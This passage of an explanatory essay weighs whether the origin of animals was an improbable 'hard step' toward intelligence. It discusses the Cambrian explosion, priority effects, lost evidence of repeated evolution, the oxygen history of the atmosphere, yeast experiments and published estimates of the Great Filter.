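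The trigger may also have been rare. Even an unlikely environmental change can affect every lineage at once, so the simultaneous changes don't show how many other planets would have had such a trigger. Halling and colleagues suggest that the Snowball Earth glaciations, between 717 and 635 million years ago, favoured larger groups of cells. That could help to explain the rise of complex bodies, but the ice had gone almost 100 million years before the Cambrian. There were also two of these glaciations, which makes a freeze seem less unusual, unless both had the same unusual cause. If the arms race was enough by itself to cause the explosion, most planets with suitable animals should have one too.

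Timing is only weak evidence of whether the explosion was a hard step. With the explosion added as a seventh step to Carter's six, and the same 5.5-billion-year window, the model gives an 8 per cent chance that it would follow the first animals within 64 million years, the gap on the younger clock. The Svalbard-based date gives a gap of about 230 million years, which raises the chance to 26 per cent. An easy step explains a short gap better, but neither figure rules out a hard one.

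### The strongest candidate

The origin of animals is the best candidate of the four for a hard step. As far as we know, it happened only once, and intelligence on Earth depended on it. Complex multicellularity comes next, though it evolved several times, which limits how improbable it can have been. The Cambrian diversification ranks lower unless its trigger was rare, and the evolution of simple groups of cells is barely a candidate.

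Guo and colleagues found high rates on the branch leading to the first animals, which suggests that animals originated through a long period of developmental change. That period might contain one very improbable step or many modest ones. Nerves are a possible bottleneck, but they would be a much weaker candidate if they evolved twice. Comb jellies have nerves but sponges don't, and biologists disagree about which of the two branched off from the other animals first. If comb jellies did, then either nerves evolved twice or sponges lost them.

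Evidence that animal-like bodies evolved more than once would change the ranking most. Some Ediacaran organisms remain hard to classify, and if any of them evolved muscles or a gut separately from animals, the evolution of such bodies would look much easier. Definite bilaterian fossils from 700 million years ago would mean a longer delay before the Cambrian explosion, which would strengthen the case for a rare trigger or another hard step in between.

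For the explosion itself to be the lucky step, biologists would have to trace the new bodies of many phyla to one change in a very late common ancestor. One of the timescales that Guo and colleagues tested, based on work by Graham Budd and Richard Mann, puts the first bilaterians at only 545 million years ago. But the fossil trails from 560 to 555 million years ago are evidence against such a late date.

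## Whether a single, late origin shows that animals are improbable

Animals look improbable because they seem to have originated only once, and late in the history of life. Mills and colleagues think neither observation requires their origin to have been improbable, and propose that there may have been no hard steps on the way to humans. A step that looks unique may have prevented itself from happening again, or may have happened several times without leaving evidence. A step that looks late may have become possible only after the planet changed. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

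### How unique animals are

Biologists call a trait that appears to have evolved only once an evolutionary singularity. Whether animals qualify depends on how specifically one describes them. At least four other living lineages have complex multicellularity, but only animals combine it with phagocytosis, the ability of cells to swallow other cells. Plant and fungal cells have rigid walls that prevent this. Animals use phagocytosis to feed, fight infection and build their bodies.

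Any trait becomes unique if it is described in enough detail, so the detail has to matter for intelligence. The lack of cell walls might matter, because cells without walls can change shape and move, as muscle cells and growing nerve cells do. But nobody has shown that a thinking organism must be built from such cells.

Even if animals originated only once, that reveals little about how likely they were to evolve. Suppose that animals have existed for 600 million years and that nothing has hindered a second origin. If the expected wait for one were 100 million years, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400. If it were a billion years, the chance would be 55 per cent, and it would be higher for longer waits. A single origin is therefore evidence that animals are not very easy to evolve. But it can't distinguish a wait of a billion years from the 3 × 10²⁵ years that, on Hanson's later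 estimate, would make the origin of animals the whole Great Filter.

### Why a trait might evolve only once

The obvious explanation for a single, late origin is that animals are improbable. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* uses the term "Black Swan events" for innovations that happened once because they needed many factors. Animals needed many parts, such as molecules that hold cells together and carry signals between them. However, their single-celled ancestors probably already used some of these parts for other purposes, so the parts didn't all have to evolve at once.

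Another explanation is a priority effect, in which the first lineage to evolve a trait fills the available niches and so prevents others from evolving it. Darwin suggested something similar about the origin of life, writing that any new living matter would today be "instantly devoured or absorbed". Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff quote that remark in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) and examine a later case, the use of light for energy.

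The ability to harvest light has evolved twice, once with chlorophyll and once with the pigment retinal. Chlorophyll systems are bulky but get more energy from each particle of light. Retinal systems consist of one small protein and deliver more energy for their size when light is plentiful. In the researchers' model, chlorophyll is better in dim light and retinal in bright light, with the crossover at less than a tenth of full sunlight. A newly evolved third system would start out inefficient and lose to one or the other at every light level. So the ability to harvest light could be fairly easy to evolve and still have only two origins.

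Burnetti and colleagues suggest that priority effects might also explain why eukaryotes and life itself seem to have arisen once, but they did not model animals. Mills and colleagues speculate that animals filled their niches faster than plants and fungi did. That is plausible, since a clump of cells just starting to feed like an animal would now have to compete with existing animals, and probably avoid being eaten by them. But a priority effect begins only after the first group succeeds, so it could explain why no second group of animals appeared, but not why the first took so long.

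The remaining possibility is that the trait evolved several times and the evidence has disappeared. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij tested this idea in 2006 by comparing the ages of supposedly unique innovations with those of repeated ones. The unique ones were significantly more likely to date from before the Cambrian, as one would expect if extinction and gaps in the fossil record gradually hide the repeats. Vermeij also looked at lineages that had independently evolved the same trait fairly recently, such as a tooth on the shell in some predatory snails. Among those with a fossil record, 50 to 75 per cent contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out without leaving a trace.

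According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Vermeij concluded that repeated evolution has probably been frequent throughout the history of life. Seemingly unique innovations tend to be old, but that alone doesn't establish his conclusion. Priority effects could produce the same pattern, since the oldest innovations have had the longest time to fill their niches. Vermeij's results make it credible that repeats have vanished, but they don't show that any particular trait evolved more than once.

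The living amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily a second origin could be overlooked. Its ancestors turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent internal organ 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists long believed that complex cells had formed such a partnership only once, with a different bacterium more than a billion years ago. The descendants of that earlier partnership include over 500,000 species of land plants, while biologists know of only three photosynthetic species in *Paulinella*'s group. If these amoebas had lived and died out before the Cambrian, their fossils would almost certainly not have revealed a second origin.

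*Paulinella* also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on priority effects, because its partnership began when algae and plants were already abundant. For animals, it shows only that an early lineage of small, soft-bodied organisms that swallowed cells could have disappeared unnoticed, and nobody has found such a lineage.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues answer Carter's point about lateness by arguing that Earth was uninhabitable for humans, and for animals, during much of its history. On this view, a given evolutionary change could happen only in a "permissive environment", meaning one that no longer prevented it. This explains why the change didn't come earlier, but not how it came about.

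Oxygen is the best-studied example. Geologists measure ancient oxygen as a percentage of the present atmospheric level, or PAL, and broadly agree on these stages:

| Time | Oxygen in the air (% PAL) |
|---|---|
| Until 2.4–2.2 billion years ago | below 0.001 |
| The next billion years and more | at least 1–10 on the usual estimates, but possibly 0.05–1 |
| From about 800 million years ago | variable and rising |
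| Since 420–400 million years ago | close to 100 |

Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need oxygen at 53 to 59 per cent of its present atmospheric level. Open fires need almost 88 per cent. Earth has therefore reliably had enough oxygen for humans for only the last 9 per cent or so of its history, which is a good reason for our late arrival that doesn't involve improbable mutations.

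The case is weaker for animals because they need much less oxygen. Theory and experiments on living species suggest a minimum of about 0.1 to 1 per cent PAL, and geologists disagree about when the air reached that level. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues argued that there was enough oxygen for animals 1.4 billion years ago. Planavsky and colleagues replied that there was no evidence for this. If there was enough oxygen then, animals took another 600 to 800 million years to appear, depending on which molecular clock is right, and oxygen doesn't explain the delay. If there wasn't, animals may have evolved soon after oxygen reached the level they needed, in which case their lateness is no evidence that they were difficult to evolve.

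The minimum oxygen level is also doubtful. It is the level a modern animal needs to stay alive, and the first animals may have needed more oxygen to evolve than to survive. Mills and colleagues call the lower limit for the origin of animals "essentially unknown".

Mills and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty with their explanation. When an environmental barrier lifts, several lineages that were ready for the change should take advantage of it at about the same time. The various complex algae may fit that pattern, but animals, with their single origin, don't. So oxygen alone can't explain why animals arose both late and only once. The explanation also needs a priority effect or lost evidence, and nobody has yet demonstrated either for animals.

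### An experiment with yeast

A little oxygen might have been worse for large bodies than none. In *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Libby and colleagues (2021) deleted a gene in yeast so that new cells stayed attached to their parents and formed branching clusters called snowflake yeast. Every day for 145 days, or about 800 generations, they grew the clusters, let a sample settle for four minutes and kept only what had reached the bottom. Larger clusters sink faster, so this favoured size.

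Yeast that couldn't use oxygen at all, the equivalent of 0 per cent PAL, evolved clusters 93 per cent larger on average. Yeast that depended on oxygen became 97 per cent larger at 72 per cent PAL. At an intermediate level, the increase was only 9 per cent, which could have been chance. (Bozdag and colleagues give the intermediate level as about 24 per cent PAL, Mills and colleagues as 27 per cent.)

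Oxygen makes cells grow faster but doesn't penetrate far into a cluster. At moderate oxygen levels, small clusters outgrow large ones because a larger share of their cells is near the surface. This advantage disappears without oxygen, and it shrinks when oxygen is abundant because more of the inner cells then get oxygen too. To test this explanation, Bozdag and colleagues engineered small and large clusters and had them compete. The large ones won with no oxygen or abundant oxygen, and lost with a moderate amount.

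The intermediate oxygen level in the experiment was still well above the usual estimates for the billion years before animals. The researchers therefore modelled a simple round organism mathematically at lower levels and found the same suppression between 0.0001 and 1 per cent PAL. The low estimates for that period fall almost entirely within this range, while the usual ones start at its upper edge. How much the result matters for Earth's history therefore depends on the same unsettled oxygen measurements.

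Animals' ancestors may also have been less vulnerable than yeast. They probably had flagella, whip-like threads that could have beaten together to drive water and oxygen through a colony, and they could probably live with or without oxygen. A control group of yeast that could also live either way grew 37 per cent larger even at the intermediate oxygen level. Yeast may have a way around the problem too. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* describes large clusters whose metabolism sets up currents in the surrounding liquid that bring them nutrients. Besides, the 2021 experiment measured clump size, and the first animals could have been tiny.

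### If oxygen was the lucky part

Someone who thinks animals are rare can accept all of this and still argue, as Webb suggests, that oxygen may never rise far enough on most planets. Geology rather than biology would then explain the silence. Mills and colleagues concede that a version of the hard-steps model with "geologic" hard steps would survive their criticism.

There are some reasons to think that oxygenation was likely. Once microbes had begun to release oxygen, it may have taken about 100,000 years to overwhelm the gases that consumed it. Alternatively, this may have taken hundreds of millions of years, while the planet's interior cooled and its volcanoes and crust changed. In either case, oxygenation required only time, and some models also produce the later rises, up to the modern level, without any special trigger.

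But oxygen has limited time to accumulate. Earth reached roughly modern oxygen levels about 4.2 billion years after it formed, and Mills and colleagues expect it to stay habitable for about 5.6 billion years in total. If the process had taken a third longer, oxygen would have reached that level only as the planet became uninhabitable. On a planet with a different mass, composition or orbit, oxygen might never accumulate. Nobody knows whether oxygen accumulated on Earth at a fast, slow or typical rate.

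The geological reply is also less specific to animals than it seems, because eukaryotic cells probably needed oxygen too, at 0.001 to 0.4 per cent PAL. A planet that missed the first rise in oxygen would therefore probably have no complex cells either. Only the later increase could make animals rare on planets that already have complex cells, which is what the proposal requires.

### The cosmic zoo and its opposite

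Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, are more confident than Mills and colleagues. They expect complex life almost anywhere that life has begun and has enough time and space. They classify innovations by the role of chance. A "Random Walk" innovation depends on something very improbable and should happen once at most. A "Critical Path" innovation reliably follows certain slow preparations. A "Many Paths" innovation can arise through many combinations of changes, so it should evolve repeatedly and by different mechanisms.

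Bains and Schulze-Makuch put both multicellular bodies and complex animals under Many Paths, the latter because muscles, eyes and segmented bodies have each evolved more than once. But all these animals inherited the same basic developmental genes. To show that the genes weren't a fluke, Bains and Schulze-Makuch point to land plants, which have specialised tissues, send electrical signals through their bodies, sometimes move quickly, and develop in more complex ways than sponges do. They argue that if animals had never existed, plants or some other lineage could eventually have evolved muscles and brains, and that this didn't happen because animals became predators first.

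This is the weakest part of the case, since no plant has a brain and the explanation for that is another priority effect. The timetable also needs adjusting. Bains and Schulze-Makuch think complex animals were highly likely within 1 to 2 billion years of the first photosynthesis, but they cite signs of photosynthesis 3.5 billion years ago, which would make the actual wait closer to 3 billion years. Their estimate works if the time is counted from the start of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which had evolved by 2.4 billion years ago.

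In Smithsonian magazine's *The Cosmic Zoo*, Schulze-Makuch places the Great Filter at the origin of life, just before technological intelligence or in our future, and rules out the steps between the first two. The original paper is more cautious and allows that oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which arose only once, may be a critical and improbable step. It also leaves open whether eukaryotes were lucky to evolve a genome whose genes are off by default, which it describes as essential for complex bodies. Either step could be a filter, but both came before animals.

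At the other extreme, Clarke (2026) calculates in the preprint *Analysis of Potential Great Filter Events in Earth's Evolutionary History* that a civilisation arises in fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ star systems. Clarke counts a condition as necessary if evolution without it would have been about 30 per cent slower, because the Sun would then have ended life on Earth before a civilisation appeared. The calculation multiplies four probabilities: 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the extinction of the dinosaurs, 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the move of vertebrates onto land, 10⁻¹² for the collision that formed the Moon, and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the layout of the solar system.

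The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are not credible. The dinosaur figure is the chance of one particular disaster, including an asteroid strike on the sulphur deposits of Yucatán and another on India, though many other disasters might have had the same effect. Clarke also assumes that egg-laying reptiles could never have produced a civilisation, although crows, which descend from dinosaurs and lay eggs, are among the cleverest animals. The figure for the Moon is an assumption. The number of stars in the observable universe is given as about 10³⁰ in the abstract but 3 × 10²³ in the introduction.

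The preprint is pessimistic, but it does not support the idea that animals are improbable, because their origin is not among the four factors. Clarke mentions multicellular life only in a list of other possible filters, and suggests that a global freeze may have been necessary for it to spread widely.

Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, doubt that anyone can calculate such probabilities from a single inhabited planet. In their account of a symposium discussion, multicellular life is one of the steps to intelligence, but the eukaryotic cell is the most common candidate for a filter in our past. They add that there may be several filters of similar strength, and that life elsewhere may develop in other directions rather than stall. For example, a planet could be covered in forests and fungi but have no animals. Complex life could then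 be common, as Bains and Schulze-Makuch expect, while animals remained rare.

### What observations could decide

Some of the work can be done on Earth. In *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, published in The Space Review, Mills and colleagues want geologists to establish when the environment first allowed each supposed hard step, and biologists to find out how often each one occurred. For animals, the most useful result would be a firm estimate of oxygen levels between 1.8 and 0.8 billion years ago.

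Other planets offer a more direct test of the geological explanation, because telescopes can look for oxygen in their atmospheres. If oxygenation is a hard step, astronomers should find planets with life whose air resembles the early Earth's, and few or none with oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on Earth-like planets, and older planets should tend to have more of it. A large sample of planets with known ages could also show whether Earth's timetable was unusual.

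Oxygen-rich air would show that a planet could support animals, but not that it had any. Early land plants are widely credited with raising Earth's oxygen to modern levels, so a planet with plants and no animals could have the same atmosphere. Smithsonian magazine suggests searching for the "red edge", a sharp increase in the light that vegetation reflects just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Finding it would be evidence of complex plant life, but not of animals.

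Signs of technology would be much more informative, since a planet with technology has presumably either evolved animals or produced technology without them. Finding no signs would be harder to interpret, because life and technology may exist in forms that telescopes can't detect. Wilman and colleagues would treat a thorough search that found life but no technology as evidence that the filter lies ahead of us. But the search would give the same result if life on those planets had never got beyond microbes and plants.
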